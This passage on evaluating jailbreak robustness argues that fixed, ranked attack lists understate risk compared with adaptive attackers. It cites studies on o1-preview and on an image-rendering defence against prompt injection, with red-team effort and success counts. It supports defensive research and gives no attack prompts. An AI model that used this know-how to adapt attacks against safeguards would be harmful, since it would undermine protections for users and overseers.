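All these methods rank a fixed list of prompts, so they cannot measure how well a determined attacker adapts to the system's replies. In *GPT-Red*, an automated attacker that could query its target and refine its attempts became more successful as it made more queries.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares live attacks with reused ones on OpenAI's o1-preview, run at five settings for how much computation it used before answering. Human red-teamers, who didn't know which setting they faced, needed the most attempts to break the highest one. But when the researchers reused 80 attacks, the top three settings performed about equally well, so testing with only those attacks would have missed the highest setting's advantage.

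This is a strong objection to using a ranking as proof of safety. Even if an unchanging attack fails in all 50 of 50 random tests, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 percent. Those failures are much weaker evidence about an attack that someone improves after reading the refusals. A success is more informative because it shows the system has a weakness, even if the attack came from a bad ranking.

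Adaptive testing is expensive, so a ranking can still help a red team decide where to spend its time. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that shows a model untrusted text as an image, seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The study also reports automated attacks separately, according to whether the attacker reused text written for the undefended channel or optimised the attack against the images. A jailbreak evaluator could likewise test the shortlist unchanged, then give red-teamers time to adapt the most promising attacks, and report both results. If the unchanged attacks all fail, the evaluator knows not to reuse them as they are, but any safety claim has to rest on the adaptive tests.
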